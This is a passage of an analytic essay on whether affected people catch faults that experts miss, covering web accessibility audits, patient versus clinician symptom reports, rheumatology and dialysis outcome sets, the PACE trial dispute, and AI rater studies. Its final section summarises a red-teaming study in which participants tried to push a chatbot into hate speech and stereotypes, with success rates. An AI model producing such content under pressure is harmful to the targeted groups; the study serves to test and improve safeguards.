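W3C also objected that some of these problems affect everyone, and so are matters of usability. Watson (2012) made the same argument about slow pages and broken links in the debate over Power's results. She thought judgements about where content belongs were too subjective for a rule, and asked whether guidelines that covered broken links would also have to cover factual errors.

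Power and colleagues reply that accessibility means that disabled people can use the web, whatever gets in their way. They add that WCAG already contains usability rules, such as helping users identify errors. They also cite earlier research in which blind and sighted people met many of the same problems, but blind people rated them as significantly more severe. This last point is the strongest, because a problem that annoys one visitor may prevent another from using the site.

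Even if the critics are right about all six uncovered categories, leaving out the 256 problems in them raises WCAG's coverage only from 50% to 62%. That leaves 430 problems with no directly relevant rule, plus the 116 that occurred on pages that followed the relevant rule.

Some needs stay outside the standard because inspectors can agree more easily on whether a picture has a text label than on whether a menu is confusing. In List Apart's *Testability Costs Too Much*, a former member of the group that wrote the guidelines blames many of WCAG 2.0's faults on the demand for testable rules. In *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2*, W3C acknowledges "significant challenges" in writing further criteria for cognitive, language and learning disabilities. Leaving a need out of the standard may therefore be sensible, provided the organisation running the site tests for it in some other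 way.

The objection also limits what the figures prove about experts, because Power and colleagues compared blind users with a document. A consultant free to comment on anything might well have noticed the museum's missing room numbers. A fairer test of her judgement would give her the same tasks and ask her to list every problem she expected a blind visitor to meet.

### Newer standards and newer tools

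The 50.4% figure applies to WCAG 2.0 and to websites of around 2010. The current version, WCAG 2.2, became an ISO standard in October 2025, according to arc42's *WCAG 2.2*. *Flow-A11y* (2026) lists the additions in version 2.2, which include rules against hiding the item that has keyboard focus and against making people enter the same information twice. These additions probably cover some faults that version 2.0 left out. None of them deals with content in unexpected places, which was the largest group of problems in Power's study that version 2.0 did not cover.

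*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026), which tests automated assessment against professional audit reports, still cites Power's study as a reason why even an exhaustive benchmark could not replace studies of people using a site. It also notes that the professional reports do not list every barrier, so a tool that finds a real fault missing from a report can appear to have raised a false alarm.

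*Flow-A11y* cites estimates that automated scanners applying fixed rules reliably detect about 30% to 57% of real WCAG failures. If those rates held for the 581 breaches in Power's data, scanners would detect between 13% and 24% of all the problems users encountered. Some faults appear only when a person, or a program imitating one, moves through the site. For example, *A11yLTLNav* (2026) describes a pop-up box with a correct label that never receives keyboard focus, so a blind user may be unable to reach it.

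Developers can find many such faults by using a screen reader themselves. In *ScreenAudit* (2025), students who tested apps with developer tools and a screen reader encountered 11 of 15 kinds of problems that blind users often have. One of the four they missed was assuming that something on the page had a function when it did not, a mistake that a tester who can see the screen may never make.

### Patients' and clinicians' reports of side effects

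In cancer trials, clinicians have traditionally recorded side effects. They grade each one using the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), a list published by the US National Cancer Institute. The list includes low blood counts, which a laboratory can measure, and nausea, which only the patient can feel.

*Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment* (Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues, 2015) compared physicians' records with patients' questionnaires in three randomised trials. The 1,090 patients had breast or lung cancer, and both sources covered appetite loss, nausea, vomiting, constipation, diarrhoea and hair loss. Physicians failed to record 41% to 74% of the cases that patients reported, depending on the symptom. Even when patients chose the strongest answer, "very much", physicians failed to record 13% to 50% of cases.

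An earlier study, *Patient Versus Clinician Symptom Reporting* (2006), found much better agreement. Basch, Iasonos and colleagues had 400 patients and their clinicians grade the same 11 symptoms on versions of the same scale. Most answers matched or differed by one grade, and the differences would rarely have changed treatment. Agreement was better for vomiting and diarrhoea than for fatigue and breathlessness, which are harder to observe. The overall agreement suggests that some of the under-reporting in the later study arose because physicians did not ask about a symptom or write it down. A better form could fix that without giving patients a larger role.

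Basch, Jia and colleagues (2009) followed 163 people with lung cancer in *Adverse Symptom Event Reporting by Patients vs Clinicians*. Patients reported symptoms earlier and more often than clinicians did, and their reports corresponded more closely to their day-to-day health. Clinicians' grades better predicted deaths and emergency visits, so replacing those grades with patients' reports would have discarded useful information.

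A patient's report that she feels sick is the natural standard for whether the symptom is present, because no later test can refute it. Her report is a weaker guide to the cause, as Prior's argument implies. The cancer itself can cause nausea, and people have blamed statins for muscle pain that they also felt on a placebo. A physician may leave a symptom off the form because she attributes it to the disease. A randomised trial makes that judgement unnecessary because it has a comparison group.

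Partly because of such findings, the National Cancer Institute developed PRO-CTCAE, a version of its list that patients complete themselves. It covers 78 symptoms, and patients report how often they occur, how severe they are and how much they interfere with daily life. Researchers can use it alongside clinicians' grades, which are still needed for signs that patients can't feel.

There is also evidence that acting on patients' reports improves care. In *Symptom Monitoring With Patient-Reported Outcomes During Routine Cancer Treatment*, Basch, Deal and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 766 patients to usual care or to reporting symptoms online, with alerts to nurses when a symptom was severe or worsening. After six months, quality of life had improved for 34% of those who reported online and 18% of the others. The online group also made fewer emergency visits and, in a later analysis, lived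 longer. PRO-TECT, a subsequent trial across 52 American practices, again found benefits for quality of life but no difference in survival.

### Ignorant outsiders and affected insiders

Blind users and cancer patients contribute knowledge that experts lack. Some software engineers have proposed inviting people precisely because they know nothing about the subject. Specialists often leave an assumption unstated because everyone around them shares it, and a newcomer may ask about it.

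Niknafs and Berry, in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, tested this with 40 teams of three students. Each team had half an hour to suggest requirements for a word processor that handles both left-to-right and right-to-left writing. The researchers chose this product because computing students who read Hebrew, Arabic or Persian generally know the difficulties well, while others hardly know them. Evaluators judged the ideas without knowing which team had suggested them.

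| Team members new to the subject | Median ideas | Median relevant ideas | Median feasible ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 7.25 | 1.75 |
| One | 16 | 8.25 | 3.5 |
| Two | 17 | 6.75 | 3.5 |
| All three | 31.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

Newcomers seem to help, but the differences between teams were not statistically significant on any measure. Education did have a significant effect, and it also differed between teams. The all-newcomer teams were made up almost entirely of undergraduates in computer science or software engineering, while the teams without newcomers were mostly graduate students, often from other technical fields. The abstract reports "some support" for mixed teams, but Niknafs and Berry concede in their discussion that the statistical analysis of the combined data provides no support.

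The experiment also counted ideas rather than faults found. It may have narrowed the contrast by first giving every team a half-hour lesson on two-way text. An experiment by Carver and colleagues, which Niknafs and Berry summarise, is closer to specification review. In it, students from outside computing detected defects in requirements better than computing students did.

In *The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Idea Generation*, Berry describes a follow-up at a software company, where four of its specialists brainstormed with four outsiders. The specialists said the session produced ideas they would not have had themselves. There was no second session with eight specialists, so having more people may have mattered more than the outsiders' lack of domain knowledge.

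In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, postgraduate students interviewed people to find out what a new system should do. They did slightly better when they already knew the subject, but whom they interviewed mattered much more. An organiser may therefore gain more from choosing the right user to interview than from choosing the interviewer.

An outsider reading the word processor's specification might ask which side of the page "the start of the line" means. She doesn't know the answer, but her question makes the team write down an assumption that it can then check. Someone who writes Hebrew every day might instead directly identify a fault, such as a price that comes out in the wrong order when pasted into a sentence, which an outsider's questions might not uncover.

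Almost any intelligent stranger can fill the first role, but only for a short time. Niknafs and Berry quote a speaker at a 1969 software conference who recommended an "intelligent ignoramus" as a reviewer and regretted that "intelligent people don't stay ignorant too long". The Hebrew writer keeps her knowledge, but she may have typed prices by hand for so many years that she no longer thinks of pasting them as a problem. An outsider watching her work could ask why she types them.

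## Records of patients changing what trials and guidelines measure

Most of the comparisons so far end when somebody finds a fault. Papers from the committees that decide what medical trials must measure also record who raised an outcome, how researchers checked it and whether later trials included it. These papers can't show how often patients are right, and those who write about a success often took part in it.

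### The symptom that nobody listed

In rheumatoid arthritis, the immune system inflames the joints. In the early 1990s, trials of treatments for the disease measured so many different things that doctors struggled to compare the trials. Researchers founded a conference called OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology), which meets every two years, and agreed on a core outcome set that every trial was to measure: pain, tender joints, swollen joints, physical function, the patient's overall rating, the clinician's overall rating and a blood marker of inflammation.

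The set had a large effect on some kinds of trial. According to *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years*, 9 of 33 shorter trials of disease-modifying drugs measured all seven outcomes before the set existed, and 17 of 20 did so afterwards. For drugs that only relieve symptoms, the figures were 2 of 50 before and 5 of 17 afterwards.

Fatigue was not among the seven outcomes, and Kirwan and Hewlett (2007) report in *Patient Perspective* that nobody mentioned it at the meetings that chose the set, although many possible outcomes were considered. Patients first took part in 2002, when 11 people with the disease, from seven countries, joined a workshop at the sixth conference. They told the researchers that the set left out well-being, fatigue and disturbed sleep. One of them later recalled that a delegate had remarked that everybody gets tired, and that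 another patient had jumped to her feet to say that this was nothing like tiredness.

Rheumatologists had already heard about fatigue from patients in clinics, and researchers had published studies of it in 1990 and 1993, one of them in a nursing journal. At the 1996 conference, discussion groups listed fatigue among the major concerns and gave eight examples of ways to measure it, but nothing came of this for six years. The 1996 episode suggests that raising the subject was not enough, and that the patients' main contribution was to make researchers take it seriously. A nurse on the original committee might have raised it as well as a patient could. One physician said that he had never thought of fatigue as a problem in this disease until he heard the patients. He then asked his own patients, and nearly all of them said they had it.

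### From testimony to a measure

A trial can't measure "a complete wipe-out" until someone turns it into a question with a scale. The answers need to stay the same while the patient's condition is stable and change when it changes. They should also add information that the existing seven measures don't provide. If fatigue had failed any of these tests, adding it would have taken some of every future participant's time for little benefit.

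Researchers first checked whether other patients agreed. Focus groups at five British centres consistently named fatigue as an important outcome, and four Swedish groups broadly agreed. Another team sent a questionnaire to 323 British patients, who ranked fatigue and well-being below pain and independence but above joint symptoms.

An Irish study of 58 women shows how a survey can miss such an outcome. In the first round, the women rated pain as their most important symptom, but the researchers had not asked about fatigue. Four years later, after the 2002 workshop, the researchers added fatigue, and it replaced pain as what the women most wanted to improve. Their illness or treatment may have changed in the meantime, but even with more women, the first questionnaire could not have shown how important fatigue was to them.

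The next obstacle was measurement. A systematic search found 23 scales that researchers had used to measure fatigue in this disease. Six had reasonable evidence of validity. At the 2004 conference, 95% of delegates agreed that fatigue was an important symptom, but the motion on the core set was only that fatigue might warrant consideration after further work.

That work went before 80 people, 20 of them patients, at a workshop in 2006. Kirwan, Minnock and colleagues (2007), in *Patient Perspective*, a companion paper with the same main title, describe how they tested whether fatigue duplicated the existing measures. They took patients' changes over the course of treatment and tried to predict the change in each measure from the changes in all the others. The part they could not predict was that measure's unique contribution. They then scaled these contributions to add up to 100% within each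 study:

| Measure | Ottawa, 1,043 patients | Dublin, 53 patients | Bristol, 24 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 13% | 22% | 27% |
| Pain | 5% | 19% | 10% |
| Physical function | 16% | 7% | 14% |
| Swollen joints | 13% | 16% | 17% |
| Tender joints | 11% | 20% | 13% |
| Patient's overall rating | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| Clinician's overall rating | 11% | not included | 6% |
| Blood marker of inflammation | 26% | 8% | not included |

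If every measure had contributed equally, each would have contributed about 14% in Dublin and Bristol and 12.5% in Ottawa. Fatigue contributed more than that in all three, so dropping it would have lost at least as much as dropping a typical core-set measure.

A weakness of this test is that a badly designed scale would also seem to make a large unique contribution, because random error is unpredictable too. In one small check, 12 patients rated their fatigue twice before starting a new treatment, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.65, so a good deal of the variation could be noise. Fatigue scores fell when patients received treatment, which is stronger evidence for the scale because pure noise would not shift in one direction. In three studies with between 15 and 49 patients, the average change in fatigue was 0.9 to 1.4 times the standard deviation of the changes, about as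 large as the changes in pain and physical function.

In the final session's vote, 89% agreed that studies of rheumatoid arthritis should measure fatigue whenever possible. By then the delegates had evidence beyond the patients' word, and it could have gone against the patients. If the seven existing measures had predicted fatigue almost perfectly, a new scale would have been hard to justify, even though the patients would still have been right about how they felt.

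### What trials did after the vote

The vote recommended measuring fatigue in addition to the core set, a distinction that seems to have mattered. Kirwan and de Wit (2011), in *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT*, wrote that fatigue had joined the core set and was "now widely measured". Both had helped run the patient workshops and drew partly on personal experience.

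In *Fatigue, Coping, Sleeping Disorders and Productivity Were Still Not Frequently Reported*, Kilic, Erden and colleagues (2015) compared 250 recent publications from rheumatoid arthritis trials with a review of publications from 2005 to 2007. The share that reported fatigue had risen only from 13.7% to 14.4%.

The comparison may understate the change. The share of papers reporting pain fell from 56% to 40% over the same period, even though pain was in the core set throughout, so the later sample probably contained more papers that reported only part of a trial's results. Fatigue had become more common relative to pain, but it was still reported far less often than an outcome that everyone was supposed to measure.

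The same patients had also raised sleep at the workshop, but a smaller share of the later publications, only 2.4%, reported it. Kilic and colleagues found that the few trials that measured sleep, coping or psychological state used many different tools, most of them not specific to the disease.

Fatigue has a firmer place in trials where committees included it in the core set of outcomes. For axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, the 2021 core set made measuring fatigue mandatory in all trials, according to *The Functional Assessment of Chronic Illness Therapy–Fatigue (FACIT-Fatigue) scale*. Clinicians and patients may still see the symptom differently. In *Refractory inflammatory arthritis definition and model*, a survey about arthritis that resists treatment, patients ranked fatigue and disease activity tied for first, while rheumatologists' top three were joint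 activity, stiffness and disease activity.

### Flares and the rule for counting votes

OMERACT next tried to define a flare, a period when the arthritis gets worse. Researchers needed a definition because they had begun to test whether patients in remission could reduce their medicines, and "time to flare" was an obvious outcome to measure. Patients used the word for any worsening of their symptoms, while clinicians tended to mean inflammation serious enough to require a change of treatment.

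This time patients took part from the start. *Establishing a Core Domain Set to Measure Rheumatoid Arthritis Flares* (Bykerk, Lie and colleagues, 2014) describes 14 focus groups in five countries, whose 67 members helped generate the list of things to measure. In a Delphi survey, 125 patients and 108 professionals then rated the list. Four candidates were new to the core set: fatigue, stiffness, participation (being able to take part in work, family and social life) and self-management (what patients do to control a flare before they ask for help).

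The working group decided in advance that a domain would count as core if more than 70% of all participants rated it essential. *Identifying core domains to assess flare in rheumatoid arthritis* reports ratings of 81% for participation, 79% for stiffness and 75% for self-management. Fatigue narrowly missed the threshold, at 68%.

Fatigue failed to pass the apparently neutral threshold because of who was recruited to the panel. Among patients, 76% had rated it essential, which implies that about 59% of professionals did. Patients made up 54% of the panel. If they had made up two-thirds, with the same level of support in each group, fatigue would have passed with just over 70%.

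At the 2012 conference, the group changed the rule so that a domain would be core if more than 70% of either patients or professionals supported it. Fatigue then qualified on the patients' votes. The blood tests and the clinician's overall rating also qualified, because 75% of professionals had supported them, although patients had not. In the final session, 94% of delegates endorsed the existing core domains plus fatigue, 91% endorsed stiffness, 80% participation and 78% self-management.

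Changing a rule after seeing the result deserves some suspicion. The steering committee had also spent the week talking to hesitant delegates, a fifth of whom had been unsure about the three domains other than fatigue. But the new rule is better for catching what one side has missed, because a pooled average makes a difference in knowledge look like a lack of consensus.

The group also checked the domains against patient data. In a Canadian study, people who said they were in a flare had worse scores for pain, fatigue, stiffness and participation. This is partly circular, since patients reported both the scores and the flares. Data from a Norwegian registry allowed a more independent check because a flare was also defined as an increase in treatment. Most of the proposed domains again distinguished patients in a flare from those who were not. The severity of morning stiffness was a better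 sign of a flare than how long the stiffness lasted, which researchers had usually recorded. Delegates had also endorsed self-management as an outcome, but trials could not yet measure it because no ready instrument existed.

### What dialysis patients and clinicians put first

People whose kidneys have failed may spend several hours, three times a week, connected to a haemodialysis machine that cleans their blood. For *Patient and Caregiver Priorities for Outcomes in Hemodialysis*, 82 patients and carers in Australia and Canada met in 12 groups and named 68 outcomes that mattered to them. They ranked fatigue first, followed by survival, the ability to travel and time free from dialysis.

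Evangelidis, Tong and colleagues, in *Developing a Set of Core Outcomes for Trials in Hemodialysis*, then ran a much larger Delphi survey, with 1,181 participants from 73 countries. Everyone scored each outcome from 1 to 9, and 838 people completed all three rounds. These were the outcomes on which the two groups differed:

| Patients and carers scored higher | Gap | Health professionals scored higher | Gap |
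|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to travel | 0.9 | Mortality | 1.0 |
| Dialysis-free time | 0.5 | Hospitalisation | 1.0 |
| Dialysis adequacy | 0.3 | Fall in blood pressure | 1.0 |
| Feeling washed out after dialysis | 0.2 | Vascular access complications | 0.9 |
| | | Depression | 0.9 |
| | | Cardiovascular disease | 0.8 |
| | | Target weight | 0.7 |
| | | Infection | 0.4 |
| | | Potassium | 0.4 |

Both groups gave high priority to problems with vascular access (the connection through which blood leaves and re-enters the body), dialysis adequacy, fatigue, cardiovascular disease and mortality. The professionals rated depression higher, which is surprising because people expect patients to raise that sort of outcome. The gaps between the groups may have been wider at first, because participants saw one another's scores before rating again, and Brookes and colleagues found that this can bring groups'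 ratings closer together.

Patients and professionals may have meant different things by some items. In the earlier groups, patients had defined "survival" as resilience and coping, whereas a clinician rating mortality means deaths. Two lists can therefore appear to match on an outcome that a trial would have to measure in two different ways.

Patients and carers made up only 17% of the first round, so their extra 0.9 points for travel would have raised a pooled average by only about 0.15. The investigators kept patients from being outvoted by requiring an outcome to pass separately in each group. But this rule also gave professionals a veto, and the ability to travel was not on the shared list. Under the either-group rule that OMERACT adopted for flares, an outcome that patients alone rated highly enough would have qualified.

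Requiring every group to agree can leave very few domains. In *Selection of relevant domains and instruments for the ASAS core set*, a 2026 survey about spondyloarthritis, only two of more than 20 candidate domains for routine visits, disease activity and pain, passed with all three groups in the first round. The organisers let any domain that had passed with at least one group go forward to a second round.

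Outcomes left out of the core set can still be useful. *Assessment of patient perspectives in the CONVINCE trial in end-stage kidney disease* describes how researchers planning what to ask patients in a dialysis trial consulted the longer haemodialysis list, which still included travel and dialysis-free time. They favoured concepts that several sources supported and patients considered highly relevant.

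### Infertility care and stitches without anaesthetic

Guideline writers have recorded smaller omissions that patients caught. In a Dutch study published in 2016, den Breejen and colleagues interviewed 12 infertile couples and 17 professionals before work began on a guideline for infertility care. The couples named eight main issues that the professionals had not. Most were problems with how clinics dealt with people, such as poor information and badly coordinated care. Both groups mentioned emotional support but understood it differently.

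The timing helped, because nobody had yet fixed the list of topics. But the study counted what people said in interviews, and nobody then checked how common each problem was. A professional who did not mention poor information may have known about it and assumed a clinical guideline was the wrong place to deal with it.

The other example is a guideline on self-harm that England's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) published in 2004. People who had injured themselves reported that hospital staff had stitched their wounds without anaesthetic. The guideline told staff to offer adequate anaesthetic or pain relief throughout such treatment.

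Experts could easily leave this recommendation out. Anaesthetic before stitches is ordinary practice, so a clinician drafting a guideline would assume that these patients received it. That assumption was false in at least some emergency departments, and staff who withheld pain relief were unlikely to say so. The testimony could not show how often this happened, but that hardly mattered for this recommendation, which would cost little to follow and do no harm in hospitals that already gave these patients anaesthetic.

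### The normal range in the PACE trial

Patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, also called ME, challenged a threshold used in PACE, a British trial with 641 participants. The trial compared specialist medical care alone with the same care plus cognitive behavioural therapy, graded exercise or pacing, in which patients adapt their activity to their limited energy. In the main results, published in The Lancet in 2011, 30% of participants given cognitive behavioural therapy ended up in the "normal range" for both fatigue and physical function, compared with 28% of those given graded exercise and 15% of those given specialist care alone.

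The trial scored physical function from 0 to 100. Participants had to score 65 or less to enter, because they were supposed to be substantially disabled, but the normal range began at 60. Someone could therefore enter with a score of 65, deteriorate to 60 and finish in the normal range. The fatigue thresholds also overlapped, and about 13% of participants were already in the normal range on at least one of the two measures before treatment.

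The figure of 60 came from a survey of English adults whose physical function scores averaged 84, with a standard deviation of 24. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average is a common way to mark the lower end of normal, and on a bell-shaped curve it would leave out the lowest sixth of people. Physical function scores do not follow that curve. Most healthy people score close to 100, while older and ill people form a long tail that lowers the average and widens the spread.

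An expert commentary in the same issue of The Lancet described the normal range as a "strict criterion for recovery". Patients and other readers pointed out the overlap in letters. The investigators replied that being in the normal range was not the same as having recovered. In 2013, however, they published an analysis that used the threshold of 60 as one of several criteria for recovery. Their original protocol had specified 85. By the 2013 definition, 22% of patients recovered with cognitive behavioural therapy and 22% with graded exercise, compared with 7% with specialist care alone.

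Alem Matthees, a patient, used freedom-of-information law to request the anonymised data. Queen Mary University of London refused, but a tribunal ordered it to release the data in 2016. Matthees, two other patients and the psychologist Carolyn Wilshire then applied the protocol's definition of recovery. Recovery rates fell to 7% for cognitive behavioural therapy, 4% for graded exercise and 3% for specialist care alone, and the differences were no longer statistically significant.

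The investigators answered that there is no agreed definition of recovery, that they had settled on the revised criteria before analysing the results, and that the protocol's version was too strict. They argued that a threshold of 85 would put about half of working-age people outside the normal range. Critics replied that the investigators had again misread the skewed scores, since most people of working age score above 85. The investigators had a stronger case on improvement, a less demanding outcome than recovery. When they applied the protocol's original definition of improvement, about 20% of participants given either of the two disputed treatments improved, compared with about 10% of those given specialist care alone.

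Part of this dispute is about the requirement itself, namely how well a person must be to count as recovered. But the patients were correct about the overlap, because a threshold for normal function that is lower than the threshold for disability can't be right under any definition of recovery.

A statistician without the illness could have noticed that 60 is less than 65, but the patients had a stronger reason to compare the two numbers, since doctors would use the results to decide how to treat them. Their objection that graded exercise makes many people with the illness worse is harder to assess. It rests largely on surveys of people who chose to respond, and the trial recorded serious adverse reactions in only 1% to 2% of each group. In 2021 NICE advised against exercise programmes with fixed increases, after rating the evidence for them as poor.

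The charity Action for M.E. helped to design the PACE trial, while other patient groups opposed it from the start. A committee can therefore include patients' representatives and still hear the main objection only after publication.

### When a seat on the committee adds little

Since 2012, German medical societies have had to include patient representatives when developing their highest grade of guideline. Pfisterer‐Heise, Orduhan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient involvement in the development of clinical practice guidelines in Germany*, checked all 135 such guidelines in force in March 2023. Patients sat on the groups that developed 107 of them (79%), up from 58% in a 2018 study. They had a vote in 98 of the guidelines.

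Guideline groups had 33 members on average, but 55 of the 107 groups that included patients had only one. The average number of patients was 1.5 and the maximum was six. Suppose a guideline has a fault that one patient in five has run into. A group with a single patient, however capable, has a 20% chance of including someone who has run into it. The chance rises to 59% with four patients and 74% with six.

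A survey or interviews could make up for this, but only three of the 135 guideline groups had used any such method. Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues also found just one guideline that reported training, which was for the whole group, and one that reported paying patients, which covered travel expenses. Only 28 explained how they had chosen their patients. Some groups may have done more than they reported.

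Orduhan, Pfisterer‐Heise and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Involvement in the Development of Clinical Practice Guidelines*, interviewed 23 people who had filled such seats. Most were satisfied and felt they had equal standing. A few had hardly taken part, and one described the role as a "token figure or a fig leaf". Interviewees struggled with technical language, and one found it hard to speak because she assumed the professionals knew better. Online meetings made it easier for severely ill people to attend, but also easier for other participants to forget they were there.

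The study did not count the faults that representatives found, and their satisfaction does not show that they found any. One representative proudly recalled contributing clearer wording about the support that patient organisations offer, which is useful but a much smaller contribution than identifying a missing outcome.

These representatives' backgrounds may be part of the reason. Nineteen of the 23 had a university degree, their average age was 63, and 14 had worked on more than two guidelines. Six had no experience of the conditions their guidelines covered, so they were not an affected lay group by the definition used here. Patient organisations had nominated most of the representatives. One said that a person who speaks only about her own situation is not a true representative. This view guards against the errors Prior described, but it also discourages representatives from sharing unusual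 personal details that nobody else on the committee has heard.

Researchers at OMERACT have had the same argument. Some want patients who understand research methods, and others fear that experienced patients come to agree too readily with the professionals. The first group of patients, in 2002, had little or no research experience, and they made the conference's best-known discovery. Later groups had training sessions, a glossary and guidance from experienced partners, and their individual contributions became harder to identify. Training may have made them less likely to notice what was missing, but the first outsiders to look at a list also have the best chance of finding its largest gap. The later patients also worked on everything from questionnaires to consensus statements, where nobody records who contributed which idea.

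Orduhan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which patients in Finland and Australia often preferred to meet separately from the professionals. Most of the German patient representatives valued joint discussion more, though few had tried anything else. One who had attended a patients-only meeting before the main group began work said it led to good discussions and encouraged the representatives to speak up later.

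## Controlled comparisons of affected and unaffected raters of AI systems

Guideline committees rarely record which member noticed what, but companies that test chatbots and image generators often store each rater's answers with some details about the rater. Researchers can therefore show the same output to people from different groups and compare their judgements.

### A safety policy as a specification

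An AI developer's safety policy lists what a system must not produce, such as content that promotes hatred. In the earlier notation, R is that the system does not harm people, S is the list of rules, and K includes beliefs about which words and images hurt whom. Red-teamers test a system by trying to make it produce harmful or faulty output. Raters, also called annotators, then judge the results. People cannot read every conversation, so developers also use classifiers and language models as judges.

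The question put to raters determines what their ratings can test. Asking "Did the chatbot break this rule?" checks the output against S, while asking "How harmful do you find this?" comes closer to checking it against R. An output that breaks no rule but still harms the people it describes is a specification failure. If the output does break a rule and the rater overlooks it, that is a failure of checking.

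### Matching raters to the targeted group

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) asked about rules. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot, and 286 people rated the conversations. Many participants did both jobs, and all lived in the United States.

Each red-teamer received computer-generated instructions specifying which rule to make the chatbot break and how hard to push. For the rules on hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both. Half of the attacks on each group were meant to come from its members and half from outsiders. Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If they differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate verdict.

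Annotators normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers deliberately gave some conversations to outsiders. Members alone rated 59% of the conversations about a group, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both rated the remaining 17%.

| | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who judged the hate speech rule broken | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
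| Annotators who judged the stereotypes rule broken | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke the targeted rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

For the two rules combined, members reported a breach in 45% of cases, but the paper gives the outsiders' rate as 30% in the main text, 39% in the table of results and 38% in an appendix. The combined rate should lie between the outsiders' rates for the separate rules, which are both about 41%, so the true gap between members and outsiders is probably closer to 4 percentage points than to 15.

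The hate speech result also needs some caution. Each annotator rated nearly 60 conversations on average, so a few unusually strict people could shift a group's rate, and a simple comparison of percentages does not account for this. Matched annotators also read in their instructions that a group's members are the best judges of harm to it. If outsiders did not read this, it may explain some of the difference.

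The annotators' explanations suggest that the two groups noticed different things. Members more often reported a breach when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders more often reported one when the user said something prejudiced and the chatbot failed to object. Outsiders also more often treated a disclaimer or a refusal as a reason to clear the chatbot.

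Some disagreements exposed gaps in the policy. Annotators could not agree whether a fictional story that contains stereotypes "promotes" them. One annotator found no violation in a story about two Asian girls who overcome prejudice, because it encouraged readers to stand up to discrimination. Adding raters would not settle the question, because somebody has to decide what the rule means.

### Recognising a harm and provoking one

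Belonging to the targeted group seems to have helped people recognise hate speech, but it made no measurable difference to how often they could provoke a chatbot into a breach. This is plausible because recognising an allusion requires knowing how people insult the group. Provoking a chatbot takes persistence and a few tricks, and many stereotypes are familiar to everybody.

The instructions may also have removed an advantage for members, because the researchers named a group that the chatbot might treat badly and outsiders did not need to think of one. Members might do better in a test where red-teamers choose their own targets. They may have had a modest advantage even in this test, since 41% of their attacks broke some rule, compared with 35% of outsiders' attacks.

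### Physicians, equity experts and consumers

*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) compared professionals with the public, using 17,099 ratings of answers to medical questions. Most of the answers came from Google's Med-PaLM 2. That model and the chatbot in STAR are long out of date, but the comparison of raters is still informative.

Eleven physicians and nine experts in health equity, the study of unfair differences in health, provided most of the ratings. The other raters were 262 consumers with no professional training in either field, who each rated three answers. All three groups can be compared only on one set of 240 questions, which mixed ordinary medical questions with ones written to provoke bias. Raters looked for six kinds of bias, including stereotypes, inaccuracy for some groups and failure to challenge a prejudiced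 question.

| | Physicians | Equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that reported bias | 8% | 22% | 43% |
| Answers judged biased by majority vote | 2% | 8% | 21% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Implied agreement between two raters | 87% | 70% | 52% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 86% | 66% | 51% |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often they report bias. If two people each report it at random with probability p, they agree with probability

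p² + (1 − p)²

Physicians reported bias so rarely that chance alone would produce 86% agreement, and their actual agreement was about 87%. The groups differed greatly in how often they reported bias, but raters within each group showed little agreement about which answers were biased.

Pfohl and colleagues also report Randolph's kappa, which assumes chance agreement of 50% on a yes-or-no question. The published scores are 0.52 for consumers and 0.40 for equity experts, but the 0.52 looks like the consumers' raw agreement rate. If consumers agreed 52% of the time, their kappa should be about 0.04, which would make their agreement the lowest on both measures.

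Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, while those aged 65 or over reported it in 22%, the same rate as the equity experts. The consumers were lay people, but they did not necessarily belong to the group affected by the answers they rated. The sample roughly matched the American population by age and ethnicity, but the researchers assigned questions at random, so a healthy young man might have rated an answer about pregnancy.

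### The kidney formula that most experts passed

Five physicians and five equity experts also rated each answer to nine questions that earlier researchers had written to test for racial myths in medicine. When asked how to calculate eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, Med-PaLM 2 gave a formula that multiplied the result by 1.21 for Black patients, although newer recommended formulas leave race out.

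This multiplier raises a Black patient's result from 50 to 60.5. In another answer, the model described 60 or above as normal, so the patient would appear to have healthy kidneys. Most raters reported no bias in answers that recommended race-based formulas. Only one of the five raters in each group objected when the model repeated a myth about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients.

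The consumers did not rate these answers, so nobody knows whether patients would have done better. A Black patient with kidney disease might have heard about the change of formula, but most people would have had no reason to know about it.

### What a higher flag rate can mean

Most judgements about bias or hate have no check comparable to the medical research that can settle whether a kidney formula is outdated. Pfohl and colleagues list the lack of a "ground truth" among their study's limitations. Without one, a group that flags more outputs may be catching more harm, raising more false alarms or both.

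Suppose a share h of outputs are harmful, and a group flags a share s of the harmful ones and a share a of the harmless ones. Its overall flag rate is

hs + (1 − h)a

If half of the outputs are harmful and outsiders flag 70% of those and 12% of the rest, their flag rate is 41%, the same as the outsiders' rate for hate speech in STAR. Members could reach 50% in two quite different ways:

| | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Flag rate | Flags that are correct |
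|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 70% | 12% | 41% | 85% |
| Members, if more sensitive | 88% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Members, if quicker to object | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

STAR's results fit both versions. To tell them apart, researchers need some outputs whose status they can establish independently of the raters.

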